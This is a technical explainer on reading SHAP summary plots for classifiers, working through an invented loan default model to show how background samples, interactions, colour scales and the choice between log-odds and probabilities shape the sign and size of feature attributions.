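# SHAP summary plots: reading the direction and size of feature effects in a classifier

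## From a default model's score to a SHAP value

A SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) summary plot shows how the inputs of a predictive model, called features, move its output across every case in a dataset. Each feature has a row, with one dot per case. A dot's position along the row is its SHAP value, which is how much of the difference between that case's prediction and the average output the method attributes to that feature. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP values, and *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) added the summary plot and an algorithm fast enough to compute the values for every dot.

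The arithmetic comes from game theory. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how a group of players could divide their winnings when some had contributed more than others. SHAP treats features as the players and the prediction as the winnings, as a few earlier explanation methods had done. Lundberg and Lee then proved that six existing methods belong to one family, and that within this family only Shapley's division has a certain set of desirable properties.

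### A default model and its log-odds

A default model is a classifier that estimates the probability that a loan applicant will fail to repay. Its features are facts from the application and the credit file, such as income, loan size, earlier late payments and card utilisation (the percentage of a credit card limit in use). A lender trains the model on past loans with known outcomes, then uses it to turn a new applicant's features into a default probability *p* between 0 and 1.

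Many classifiers add up contributions on the log-odds scale and convert the total to this probability at the end. The log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1−*p*)), with the natural logarithm, so a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.20 and 90% has 2.20. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so a model can keep adding contributions without producing a probability above 1. Each extra unit of log-odds multiplies the odds, *p*/(1−*p*), by about 2.72. Log-odds of *z* convert back to a probability of 1/(1+e^(−*z*)).

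SHAP values have the same unit as the output they explain, and that unit differs between software libraries. According to its documentation, the SHAP package by default explains a classifier from XGBoost, a widely used library for models made of many decision trees, in log-odds. For a random forest from the scikit-learn library, it explains probabilities. A SHAP value of 0.5 is therefore a moderate effect for the XGBoost classifier but a very large one for the random forest.

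A small invented default model with two features keeps the arithmetic visible. Its output, in log-odds, is

output = −2 + 1.5·L + 0.02·U, plus 1 if L = 1 and U is above 60.

L equals 1 for the 20% of applicants with a late payment on file and 0 for everyone else. U is card utilisation in percent, which averages 40 and is above 60 for 25% of applicants. L and U are independent, which simplifies the arithmetic but is unlikely in real credit data. For an applicant with L = 1 and U = 70, the output is −2 + 1.5 + 1.4 + 1 = 1.90, or a default probability of 87%.

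### Additive models and interactions

Without the last term, this would be an additive model, a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. Credit would then be easy to assign, because a late payment would add 1.5 and each point of utilisation 0.02 for every applicant. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as the feature's coefficient times the applicant's value minus the mean. The SHAP values would be 1.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.20 for the late payment and 0.02 × (70 − 40) = 0.60 for utilisation.

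The last term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A late payment raises the output by 1.5 at a utilisation of 50 and by 2.5 at a utilisation of 70. The extra point arises only when both conditions hold, so it belongs to neither feature alone, and any method that returns a single number per feature has to divide it between them. Much of SHAP is designed to make this division in a principled way.

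Whether a model contains an interaction also depends on the scale of its output. The additive version of the model, without the extra point, has no interaction in log-odds, because a late payment always adds 1.5. It does have one in probability, because the effect of a late payment varies with card utilisation. A late payment raises the probability from 12% to 38% (26 points) for an applicant with an unused card, and from 45% to 79% (34 points) for an applicant at 90% utilisation.

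### Filling in what is unknown

To credit a feature with part of a score, we need to know what the score would have been without it, but most models cannot run with a feature missing. An older method, Shapley regression values, retrains the model on every subset of the features, which would mean more than a million models for a default model with 20 features. SHAP instead keeps the trained model and averages its output over the values the missing features might have had.

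Values for the features treated as unknown usually come from a set of cases called a background sample. Suppose L = 1 is known and U is not. The method takes the first case in the background sample, replaces its L with the applicant's 1, keeps its own U and runs the model. It does the same with every other background case and averages the outputs. When no feature is known, the result is the model's average output over the background sample. This is the base value, from which all SHAP values are measured.

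Each of the two features can be known or unknown, which gives four combinations. With all applicants as the background sample, the averages for the applicant with L = 1 and U = 70 are as follows.

| Known features | Calculation | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 + 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 40 + 0.05 | −0.85 |
| L = 1 | −2 + 1.5 + 0.02 × 40 + 0.25 | 0.55 |
| U = 70 | −2 + 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 70 + 0.20 | −0.10 |
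| L = 1 and U = 70 | −2 + 1.5 + 0.02 × 70 + 1 | 1.90 |

The last term in each sum is the average size of the extra point. Among all applicants, 5% (20% of 25%) have both a late payment and a utilisation above 60. Once we know that L = 1, the extra point depends only on utilisation and applies in 25% of the background cases. Once we know that U = 70, it depends only on the late payment and applies in 20% of cases.

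The base value is therefore −0.85 and the output is 1.90, so the two features' SHAP values add up to 2.75. Converted to a probability, the base value is about 30%. This is generally not the average default probability among applicants, because the conversion is nonlinear, and converting an average generally gives a different result from averaging the converted values.

The background sample also determines what the applicant is compared with. If the lender used only late payers as background cases, the base value would rise to 0.55, the late payment would have a SHAP value of zero, and utilisation would account for all of the remaining 1.35, even though the model and the applicant had not changed. The zero means only that a late payment does not distinguish this applicant from other late payers. The SHAP package's documentation recommends using between 100 and 1,000 random background cases.

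*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that split a prediction among its features, describes the definition of an absent feature as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. A second part of that choice is whether to draw values for the unknown features without regard to the known ones (interventional SHAP) or from cases that resemble the applicant in the known ones (conditional SHAP). The two methods give the same result when features are independent, as L and U are.

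### Two orders, and their average

With the four averages, we can add the features one at a time and measure how much each changes the expected output. Adding L first raises the output from −0.85 to 0.55, so L contributes 1.40. Adding U then raises it to 1.90, so U contributes 1.35. In the other order, adding U first raises the output from −0.85 to −0.10, so U contributes only 0.75. Adding L then raises it to 1.90, so L contributes 2.00.

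| Order | Credit to L | Credit to U | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| L first, then U | 1.40 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| U first, then L | 2.00 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Average (the SHAP values) | 1.70 | 1.05 | 2.75 |

Both orders account for the full 2.75, but the split between the features differs by 0.60. The difference comes entirely from the extra point, most of which goes to whichever feature is added second, because that feature completes the combination. Nothing in the model or the application justifies putting one feature first, since the lender has both facts at the same moment, so SHAP weights every order equally and takes the average. The late payment receives 1.70 and the utilisation 1.05.

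The additive part of the model contributes 1.20 of L's 1.70 and 0.60 of U's 1.05, as it did when the model had no interaction. The remaining 0.50 and 0.45 are their shares of the extra point, which is worth 0.95 to this applicant because the base value already contains 0.05 of it. L gets slightly more because late payments are rarer than high utilisation. A reader cannot recover this breakdown from the two totals alone.

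In models with more features, the order can matter a good deal. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* uses a random forest trained on data about *Titanic* passengers. For a single passenger's prediction, ten random orders of the features produce clearly different contributions.

### The Shapley formula and its properties

For any number of features, the average over all orders is

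$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

$\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$ for the applicant $x$. $N$ is the set of all $M$ features. $S$ is a set of features that excludes $i$, and $|S|$ is its size. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. $f_x(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have values from the background sample. The term in square brackets is the change in that average when feature $i$ also takes the applicant's value.

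The fraction weights each set $S$ by the proportion of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The exclamation mark denotes a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, the number of ways to arrange three things in a row. All the features can be arranged in $M!$ ways, those before $i$ in $|S|!$ ways, and those after it in $(M-|S|-1)!$ ways. With two features, both weights are 1/2, and the formula for the late payment is ½ × (0.55 + 0.85) + ½ × (1.90 + 0.10) = 1.70. With three features, the empty set and the set of both other features each have a weight of 1/3, and the two sets with one other feature each have a weight of 1/6.

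Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only formula in its family with the following properties.

- Local accuracy: the base value and the SHAP values of all features add up to the model's output for the case.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input receives a SHAP value of zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other features are, the SHAP value of that feature does not fall.

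A later paper on tree-based models, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019), states missingness more usefully. A feature gets a value of zero if adding it never changes the expected output, whichever other features are already known.

Local accuracy holds in the example, since −0.85 + 1.70 + 1.05 = 1.90, but it is the weakest argument for averaging because each of the two orders satisfies it separately. A single order can, however, violate consistency. Lundberg and colleagues demonstrate this in the 2018 paper with two small decision trees that score the risk of a disease from two symptoms, fever and cough. In the first tree, a patient with both symptoms scores 80 and everybody else scores 0. Each combination of symptoms is equally common, so the average is 20, and the two symptoms together account for the 60 points between the average and that patient's score. The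 second tree is the same except that a cough adds 10 points by itself.

The rival method in their comparison, which the programmer Ando Saabas proposed in 2014, assigns credit in the order that the tree splits on features. The first tree splits on fever first, so fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40. The second tree splits on cough first, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. Cough is more important to the score in the second tree, yet its credit drops from 40 to 25. Averaging over both orders instead raises the credit for cough from 30 to 35 and leaves fever at 30. A plot that ranks features is of little use if a feature can fall in the ranking when its influence grows.

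The same paper reports a small user study in which 34 people recruited online saw the first tree and divided the 60 points as they thought best. The most common answer was the equal split that SHAP gives. This is mild support for SHAP at most, because the two symptoms play identical roles in that tree, which makes an equal split the natural answer. The study doesn't show whether people would agree with SHAP on a default model with dozens of unequal features.

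The uniqueness result is also limited, because it holds only once $f_x$ is fixed. Two analysts who use different background samples can report different SHAP values for the same applicant, as the comparison with late payers showed, even if both sets of values satisfy all of the properties.

### Why Tree SHAP made whole datasets affordable

The number of sets in the formula doubles with every added feature. Twenty features have 2^20 subsets, or about a million, and a summary plot needs SHAP values for every applicant in the dataset. Methods that work for any type of model avoid the full sum by sampling some of the subsets or orders, which leaves random error in each value. In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that reducing this error to a low level for a kidney disease dataset with 333 features would take almost two days of processor time.

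Tree SHAP, the algorithm from the 2018 paper, computes SHAP values exactly for models made of decision trees. A decision tree sends a case down a series of yes-or-no splits until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number, and a model such as XGBoost adds up the numbers from hundreds or thousands of trees. To find a tree's expected output for one set of known features, one can follow the applicant's branch at each split on a known feature and both branches at each split on an unknown feature, weighting each of the two by the proportion of training cases that went that way. The tree already stores the counts of training cases, which take the place of a background sample.

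The direct calculation is slow because it repeats this walk for each subset. Tree SHAP goes down each tree once and tracks the proportion of all subsets that would reach each leaf. It keeps a separate tally for each subset size, because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on size. A path to a leaf can't involve more features than it has splits, so the work grows with the depth of the tree instead of doubling with each feature. The SHAP values of a sum of trees are the sums of the trees' SHAP values, so Tree SHAP can process each tree separately and add the results.

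In big-O notation, which describes how running time grows and ignores constant factors, the time to explain one case falls from $O(TL2^M)$ to $O(TLD^2)$. $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ is the largest number of leaves in any tree (not the late payment), $M$ is again the number of features and $D$ is the maximum depth. For a default model with 20 features and trees of depth 6, $2^M$ is 1,048,576 and $D^2$, which replaces it, is 36. Lundberg and colleagues reported that a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain. If that is the time for one applicant, a portfolio of 30,000 would take about 40 minutes, whereas the direct method would not finish in any practical amount of time.

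An explicit background sample makes SHAP values slower to compute. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) point out in *WOODELF-HD* that the SHAP package's running time in this mode includes a term that grows with the number of explained cases multiplied by the number of background cases. Newer algorithms, including theirs, replace this product with a sum, which makes large background samples practical.

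The version that relies on the counts stored in the trees has also become faster. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) replaced most of the bookkeeping with a calculation at eight fixed points, and ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as Tree SHAP on an ordinary processor. The release notes for XGBoost *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)* list it as the library's new implementation. The SHAP package calls XGBoost's own code when it explains an XGBoost model in this way, so its users get the faster method by updating XGBoost.

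## How a summary plot is drawn

Running Tree SHAP on a lender's whole portfolio gives a table of SHAP values, with one row per applicant and one column per feature. The lender already has a table of the applicants' feature values in the same shape. A summary plot needs only these two tables. The SHAP values determine where the dots go, and the feature values determine their colours.

### From two tables to rows of dots

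Five applicants from the invented default model are enough to show how a summary plot is drawn. Applicant E is the late payer with 70% utilisation from the earlier calculation.

| Applicant | Late payment | Card utilisation | SHAP value of late payment | SHAP value of utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 10% | −0.325 | −0.625 |
| B | No | 30% | −0.325 | −0.225 |
| C | No | 80% | −0.425 | 0.875 |
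| D | Yes | 20% | 1.300 | −0.550 |
| E | Yes | 70% | 1.700 | 1.050 |

Each feature has one row in the plot. In the utilisation row, A's dot goes at −0.625, D's at −0.550, and so on up to E's at 1.050. A's dot is blue because 10% is the lowest utilisation in the table, and C's is red because 80% is the highest. C's dot is to the left of E's even though C has higher utilisation, because E's late payment adds to the effect of a heavily used card. A vertical line marks zero, where a feature does not change the output.

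In the late payment row, A and B both belong at −0.325, so their dots are stacked. The Python package shapiq, whose version of the plot adapts SHAP's code, divides the width of each row into 100 bins. It takes the dots in each bin in random order, placing the first on the row's centre line and the rest alternately above and below it. It then rescales the stacks to fit the height of the row.

In a portfolio of 30,000 applicants, the late payment row would have four piles of dots. On the left, 18,000 blue dots would lie at −0.325 and 6,000 at −0.425. On the right, 4,500 red dots would lie at 1.30 and 1,500 at 1.70. The smallest pile would be a twelfth as tall as the largest. Because shapiq rescales each row separately, a reader can compare pile heights within a row but not between rows.

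Every applicant has one dot in each row, but nothing connects an applicant's dots across rows, so the plot can't show how one applicant's SHAP values add up to a prediction. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) recommend showing this with a waterfall plot, which lists the contributions to a single prediction one by one.

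### Which features get a row, and in what order

By default, SHAP sorts the rows by mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average distance of a feature's dots from zero. For the five applicants this is 0.815 for late payments and 0.665 for utilisation, so late payments get the top row. SHAP's guide to the function, *beeswarm plot* (another name for the summary plot), says that this order favours broad average effects over rare but large ones. It suggests sorting by the largest absolute value instead to find features that strongly affect the predictions for a few people.

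The two orders can differ sharply. Suppose the lender adds a feature for recent bankruptcy, which applies to 1% of applicants, is independent of the other features and adds 3 to the log-odds. Its SHAP value is 2.97 for those applicants and −0.03 for everyone else. Its mean absolute value across all applicants is only 0.06, about a tenth of the 0.56 for late payments. But bankruptcy would come first if the features were sorted by largest absolute value, because the SHAP values for late payments never exceed 1.70.

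The choice matters more when the plot has no room for every feature. SHAP's function reference gives a default of ten rows, which the analyst can change. In a model with 50 features, the bankruptcy feature could easily be left out. SHAP can combine the remaining features in a row that shows the sum of their SHAP values. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.47.0 of March 2025 made it possible to omit this row. A dot near zero in this row may mean that the remaining features hardly matter for that applicant, or that large positive and negative values cancel.

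### What the colours stand for

The colour scale runs from blue for low feature values through purple to red for high ones. The example in SHAP's guide is a model that predicts from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s. Age is in the top row, and its blue dots show that the model predicts a lower chance of earning that much for young people.

"High" means high relative to the rest of the dataset, which may be very different from what an expert would call high. Padmanabhan and colleagues give the example of a cholesterol reading that is high on the plot but is normal, or reflects good control in a patient who takes statins. Similarly, a utilisation of 40% might be red in a portfolio of cautious borrowers and blue in one of heavily indebted borrowers.

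Extreme values can make the colours useless. In shapiq, the colour scale runs from a feature's smallest value to its largest, and *SHAP Interaction Plot*, a help page for the R package shapviz, describes the same rule for that package's beeswarm plots. If most applicants earn between $20,000 and $100,000 and one earns $2 million, an income of $100,000 is only 4% of the way from blue to red, so almost every dot in the income row looks equally blue. Cutting the scale off at, say, the 5th and 95th percentiles avoids this by giving all values beyond those limits the full blue or the full red. SHAP's function reference does not specify which rule the package follows, so an analyst with very skewed features should check the code or cap the values that set the colours.

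Missing values need their own colour. The model receives a blank in the data as an input, which is different from SHAP treating a feature as unknown during its calculation. XGBoost has a branch for missing values at each split, so a missing income can have a large SHAP value. shapiq draws these dots in grey at their usual horizontal position. SHAP's reference describes grey marks for missing values only for the dependence plot, a scatter plot of one feature's SHAP values against the feature's own values. There, SHAP draws them as grey ticks along the vertical axis.

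Categorical features are harder to colour because the colour scale needs numbers. shapiq accepts only numeric data, and shapviz converts other features to numbers first. The heart disease data that Padmanabhan and colleagues use have four types of chest pain, numbered from 1 for typical angina to 4 for patients without symptoms. The plot therefore gives patients without symptoms the colour for the highest value. A loan default model that numbers loan purposes from 1 to 8 would have the same problem, and readers would need a list of the codes to interpret the colours in that row.

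Readers need to know how a feature is coded, even when it has only two values. In a mortality plot from the 2019 paper by Lundberg and colleagues, men are blue and women are red, but in the heart disease data men have the higher code and so get the colour for high values. When a two-valued feature has a strong, consistent effect, its dots tend to form separate clusters, as they do for sex in the heart disease plot, so the row is easy to read once the reader knows the coding.

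### The mortality plot of 2018

Lundberg and colleagues introduced the summary plot in a 2018 paper as an alternative to the bar chart of feature importance. They objected that a bar chart doesn't show how widely a feature's effects vary between cases or how those effects relate to the feature's value. Their example was an XGBoost model that used 14 features to estimate the risk of death among 9,932 people over up to 20 years. The data came from NHANES I, a US health survey from the early 1970s with a follow-up study that recorded deaths. The plot has one row per feature and one dot per person in each row, for a total of 139,048 dots.

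Age is the most important feature in this plot. Its row changes smoothly from blue to red as the SHAP values rise, because the model's risk estimate climbs steadily with age. The row is thicker at ages that are more common in the survey. Systolic blood pressure has a large effect only for a minority of people with high readings. A bar chart would not show this difference between the two features.

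Many of the rows have a long tail to the right and none to the left. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that extreme measurements can greatly raise a person's risk of death but can't greatly lower it. The 2019 paper reports the same pattern in a larger model, with 14,407 people and 79 features, and interprets it as a sign that there are many ways to die unusually early and few to live unusually long. But both models use data from the same survey, so the second result is not independent confirmation.

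The asymmetry is also partly arithmetic. When features are independent and the plot shows the background sample itself, the SHAP values in each row average zero. Many small negative values must then offset a few large positive ones, as with the bankruptcy feature's −0.03 and 2.97. The substantive finding is that the rare values are the ones that raise the predicted risk, and the short left side follows almost automatically from that.

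The tails are also the main evidence that the plot brings out rare effects. This seems to contradict Padmanabhan and colleagues, who advise against the plot when an important subgroup has very few patients, because the dots of the majority may cover theirs. Both can be right, because a small group's visibility depends on where its dots fall. In a portfolio of 30,000, the 300 bankrupt applicants at 2.97 would stand out because nobody else is near them. But 300 recent immigrants with SHAP values for income between −0.1 and 0.1 would disappear among thousands of other dots, even if income affected their scores in the opposite direction from everyone else's. Plotting the group separately solves this, provided the analyst keeps the original background sample. A new sample would change the base value and make the two plots hard to compare.

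### Bars and violins

SHAP's bar plot shows the mean absolute SHAP value of each feature, which also determines the order of the rows in the summary plot. SHAP's guide shows the connection by plotting the absolute values as a single-colour beeswarm, where the mean of the dots in each row is the length of that feature's bar. The bar for bankruptcy would be 0.06 long. A feature that moved every applicant's log-odds by 0.06 in either direction would have an identical bar, although a lender would have good reason to treat the two features differently. The bar plot is adequate for ranking features, and it is easier to read than the summary plot when a model has dozens of them.

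A violin plot replaces the dots with a smooth outline that is wider where SHAP values are more common. SHAP's *Scatter Density vs. Violin Plot* compares dot and violin versions on a model trained on diabetes data. In the 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues pointed out that stacked dots resemble a violin plot but do not depend on an arbitrary choice of how much to smooth. SHAP's violin version draws outliers as separate points because an outline estimated from a few cases would be unreliable.

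Colour also has a different meaning in the violin version, where it represents the average feature value at each position. If half the applicants at a position have very low utilisation and half have very high utilisation, the violin is purple there, just as it would be if they all had medium utilisation. The dot version would show the first group as a mixture of blue and red dots.

SHAP also offers a layered violin plot, which divides a feature's values into groups, such as those between the 5th and 10th percentiles, and draws a smoothed shape for each. The shapes are stacked with the lowest values in the middle and the highest at the edge. This order has no meaning, but a reader could easily look for one. The number of rows also differs, since SHAP's violin function shows 20 features by default. Two plots of the same model may therefore include different features only because an analyst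 used different functions.

### Objections to the flattened curve and its colours

In *INSTASHAP*, a paper on additive models that produce their own SHAP values, Enouen and Liu (2025) accept that the summary plot holds a lot of information but think it presents that information poorly. In an additive model, each feature has a curve that relates its value to its effect on the output. A summary plot collapses each curve onto a single line and stacks the lines. The position of a dot still shows the size of the effect, but only its colour shows the feature's value, and people read colours much less precisely than positions.

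A summary plot loses the most information when a feature's effect rises and falls repeatedly or follows a cycle. Suppose a model predicts loan default using the hour at which an applicant submitted the form, and the risk is highest around midnight. An application at 23:00 is red and one at 00:00 is blue, although they are an hour apart and have nearly the same effect. The right-hand end of the row would mix red and blue, and a reader could not tell that the risk has a single peak at night.

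They also object to the colours themselves. Red and blue stand for feature values in a summary plot, but elsewhere SHAP uses them for the direction of an effect. In plots of single predictions, for example, red features push the output up and blue ones push it down. If low incomes raise the predicted risk of default, the dots on the right of the income row are blue, and a reader who has just looked at a plot of a single applicant may think they lower the risk. Enouen and Liu add that a scale with two contrasting ends suits quantities with a natural midpoint, such as a SHAP value of zero. Most features have no such midpoint, and a scale that runs from dark to light would suit them better.

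These are reasonable points, though Enouen and Liu support them with general principles of data visualisation and an illustration, not a test with readers. They would prefer readers to look at the curve for every feature. For those who will not, they suggest removing the colour from the summary plot or reporting only a measure of spread, such as the variance of each feature's SHAP values.

The second suggestion leaves out too much information. SHAP's diabetes example begins with a grey violin plot, in which the most important feature moves predictions a long way in both directions. Until colour is added, the plot doesn't show whether high or low values raise the prediction. A variance leaves out the direction too, which is the most useful part of the plot for a lender who wants to know whether higher utilisation counts for or against an applicant.

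Changing the colours is a better compromise. SHAP's function accepts other colour scales, and Padmanabhan and colleagues use one that runs from purple to yellow, which avoids confusing colour with the direction of an effect. The plot still flattens each feature's curve, but this keeps it compact. Fifty separate curves are a lot to inspect with no indication of where to start. A summary plot ranks the features on one page and gives a first impression of their effects, so the analyst can choose a few for dependence plots, which restore the curve.

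## What the position of a dot says about direction and size

A dot to the right of the vertical line means that the feature raised that applicant's output relative to the base value, and a dot to the left means that the feature lowered it. Applicant E has a dot at 1.70 in the late payment row but is not necessarily a bad risk, because E's dots to the left of the line in other rows could outweigh it.

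A dot's position depends on both the direction of the relationship and whether the applicant's value is high or low, so a reader needs the colours to separate the two. Applicant A's utilisation has a SHAP value of −0.625 because higher utilisation raises the predicted risk and A's utilisation is only 10%. The sign of a SHAP value is easy to confuse with the direction of the relationship. For example, *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), which examines a credit card default model, describes negative SHAP values as a negative relationship with the predicted probability of default.

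A feature can affect the applicant's prediction even if its dot is at zero. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) construct models where this happens in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. One version of their simplest example has two yes-or-no features, with all four combinations equally common. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is "yes". When the first is "no", the output is 3 if the second is "yes" and −5 if it is "no". The average output is 0.

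When both features are "yes", the first has a SHAP value of 0 and the second has a SHAP value of 1. Yet changing only the first feature would raise the output from 1 to 3, while changing only the second would leave it at 1. The first feature's SHAP value is 0 because learning that feature raises the expected output from 0 to 1 if the second is unknown but lowers it from 2 to 1 if the second is known, and these two effects cancel.

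Létoffé and colleagues conclude that such values mislead people. That is fair if the reader wants to know which feature to change, but SHAP values explain the distance from the average output instead. The whole row also shows more than the single dot. The first feature's SHAP values across the four combinations are −2, 0, 0 and 2, so the plot would still show that the feature matters.

### Swapping the classes

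A model that estimates the probability of default, *p*, also gives the probability of repayment, 1 − *p*. The log-odds of repayment are the log-odds of default with the sign reversed, so explaining repayment instead of default reverses the sign of every SHAP value. The SHAP value for E's late payment changes from 1.70 to −1.70, and the base value changes from −0.85 to 0.85.

The new plot is a mirror image of the old one. Each dot keeps its colour, so a row with red dots on the right now has them on the left. The rows stay in the same order because the absolute values are unchanged. The same reversal happens on the probability scale. Létoffé and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that every flaw they identify in a yes-or-no classifier also occurs in the classifier that gives the opposite answers.

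The label on the horizontal axis should name the class being explained. If a lender's data use 1 for a good loan and 0 for a default, dots on the right usually mean lower risk, and a reader who assumes they mean higher risk will get every effect backwards.

With three or more classes, each class needs its own plot, and no two plots have to be mirror images. For a model that sorts patients into three levels of urgency, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) uses the log-odds of one level against the other two combined. If the outputs are probabilities, a feature's SHAP values for one case add up to zero across the classes, because the probabilities add up to 1. So a feature that makes default more likely must make at least one other outcome less likely, but the plot for default does not show which.

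### The comparison group behind the sign

The sign also depends on the background sample, even though the model's prediction for the applicant does not. Suppose an additive model contains the term 0.02·U, where U is utilisation in percent, and an applicant's utilisation is 50%. If utilisation in the background sample averages 40%, the SHAP value is 0.02 × (50 − 40) = +0.2. If it averages 60%, the SHAP value is −0.2.

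In an additive model, changing the background sample moves all the dots in a row by the same amount. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) proves this for a weighted naive Bayes classifier, which adds one weighted log-odds term per feature. The gap between two applicants' SHAP values for a feature therefore doesn't depend on the background sample. In the example above, applicants with utilisations of 50% and 30% are always 0.4 apart. Comparing two dots in a row is safer than reading the sign of one, because the shift can change a dot's sign.

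Interactions remove this guarantee, and the changes can be large. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and trained a tree-based default model on them. They then used Shapley values for groups of related features to compare declined applicants with people who had narrowly passed. One declined applicant had a recent serious delinquency and a utilisation of 53%. The table gives the contributions to this applicant's excess log-odds of default relative to two groups of 50 people who passed.

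| | Random near-passing group | Most similar near-passing group |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilisation in the group | 53% | 27% |
| Share with a delinquency | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |

Revolving credit here means card limit, balance and utilisation combined. Compared with the random group, the applicant had ordinary card use, but the delinquency stood out. Everyone in the similar group also had delinquencies, so heavy card use became the main difference.

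Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change was unusually large. Across all the declined applicants they examined, the choice of comparison group still mattered more than the model's errors. Switching groups changed the largest contribution for 32% of them, while replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated data changed it for only about 7%.

Neither group is the right comparison in every case. The official interpretations of Regulation B, the US rule that requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, describe comparisons both with all applicants and with those at or slightly above the passing score. A summary plot should have a label naming its background sample, because the explanation of why an applicant is riskier depends on whom the applicant is compared with.

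The sign is also an unreliable guide to what an applicant should change. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that outputs *x*₁ − *x*₂² and a person with *x*₂ = 4. This person's SHAP value for *x*₂ is −16 + 13 = −3 if *x*₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, but −16 + 28 = +12 if it is spread evenly between 2 and 8. Raising *x*₂ would lower this person's output in either population.

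Small differences between background samples can reverse the sign of a SHAP value only if it is near zero. Suppose utilisation has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The average of 100 random background cases will then typically differ from the population average by about 3 points, which shifts each dot in the additive example by 0.06. That could reverse the sign of a SHAP value of 0.03, but not one of 0.5.

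### From log-odds to percentage points

Equal distances on the log-odds scale can correspond to different changes in probability. A shift of +0.7 roughly doubles the odds of default whatever the starting risk, but the change in percentage points depends on that risk.

| Risk before | Risk after a shift of +0.7 | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 33.5% | 13.5 |
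| 50% | 66.8% | 16.8 |
| 90% | 94.8% | 4.8 |

SHAP values are easier to translate into odds, because a value of φ always multiplies the odds by e^φ. In *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation*, Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021) used this approach to read a model that predicted which of 1,534 stroke patients would leave hospital with a significant disability. SHAP values for the most important feature, a score of stroke severity, differed by at most about 0.8, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.2 in the odds. A high ratio of albumin to globulin, two blood proteins, had a SHAP value of about −0.3, which multiplies the odds by about 0.74.

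A SHAP value in log-odds has no unique equivalent in percentage points, because the change in probability depends on the order in which the values are added. E's log-odds rise from −0.85 to 1.90, which raises the probability from 30% to 87%. If we add the late payment's 1.70 first, it raises the probability by 40 points and utilisation raises it by 17. If we add utilisation's 1.05 first, it raises the probability by 25 points and the late payment raises it by 32. To get one answer in percentage points, the analyst has to compute SHAP values for the probability instead of the log-odds.

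The choice of scale depends on the purpose. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* argues for log-odds when a model is very confident. In its example, a medical note contains two redundant warning signs. Deleting one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 98.9% to 94.3%, so an attribution in probabilities makes the sign look almost unimportant. This is a good reason to use log-odds when studying how a model weighs evidence, but a lender estimating losses has good reason to care that the probability barely moved.

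The choice between log-odds and probabilities can also change the order of the rows. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows a summary plot of the same model in each unit, and the two plots rank the features differently. If a feature mainly separates very safe borrowers from extremely safe ones, its dots can spread widely in log-odds but stay close together in probabilities, because the predicted probability of default is close to zero for both groups.

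### Opposite signs on two scales

The log-odds and the probability always rise and fall together, so one would expect a feature's SHAP values to have the same sign on both scales. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, show that they can differ. They study logistic regression, which is additive in log-odds, and its close relative probit regression, with two independent, normally distributed features. After rescaling the features to have an average of zero, they write the log-odds as

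output = β₀ + *x*₁ + *x*₂.

The SHAP values in log-odds are *x*₁ and *x*₂. In probabilities, each feature's SHAP value also depends on the other feature and on how widely both features vary.

The disagreement arises because averaging probabilities gives a different result from averaging log-odds. Sudjianto and Burakov illustrate this with two equally likely cases with log-odds of 0 and 4, which correspond to probabilities of 50% and 98%. The average log-odds are 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, but the average of the two probabilities is 74%. Variation in unknown features pulls the average probability towards 50%, and learning a feature removes some of that variation.

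Suppose a model that predicts default has β₀ = −1 and standard deviations of 2 for *x*₁ and 1 for *x*₂. The average log-odds are −1, but the average probability is about 36%. An applicant with *x*₁ = 0.2 and *x*₂ = 0 has log-odds of −0.8, slightly above average, but a default probability of 31%, which is below average. The SHAP value of *x*₁ is +0.2 in log-odds and, with the approximation that Kumar and Chandran use for logistic regression, about −3 percentage points in probability. This applicant's dot would therefore be on the right in a plot of log-odds and on the left in a plot of probabilities.

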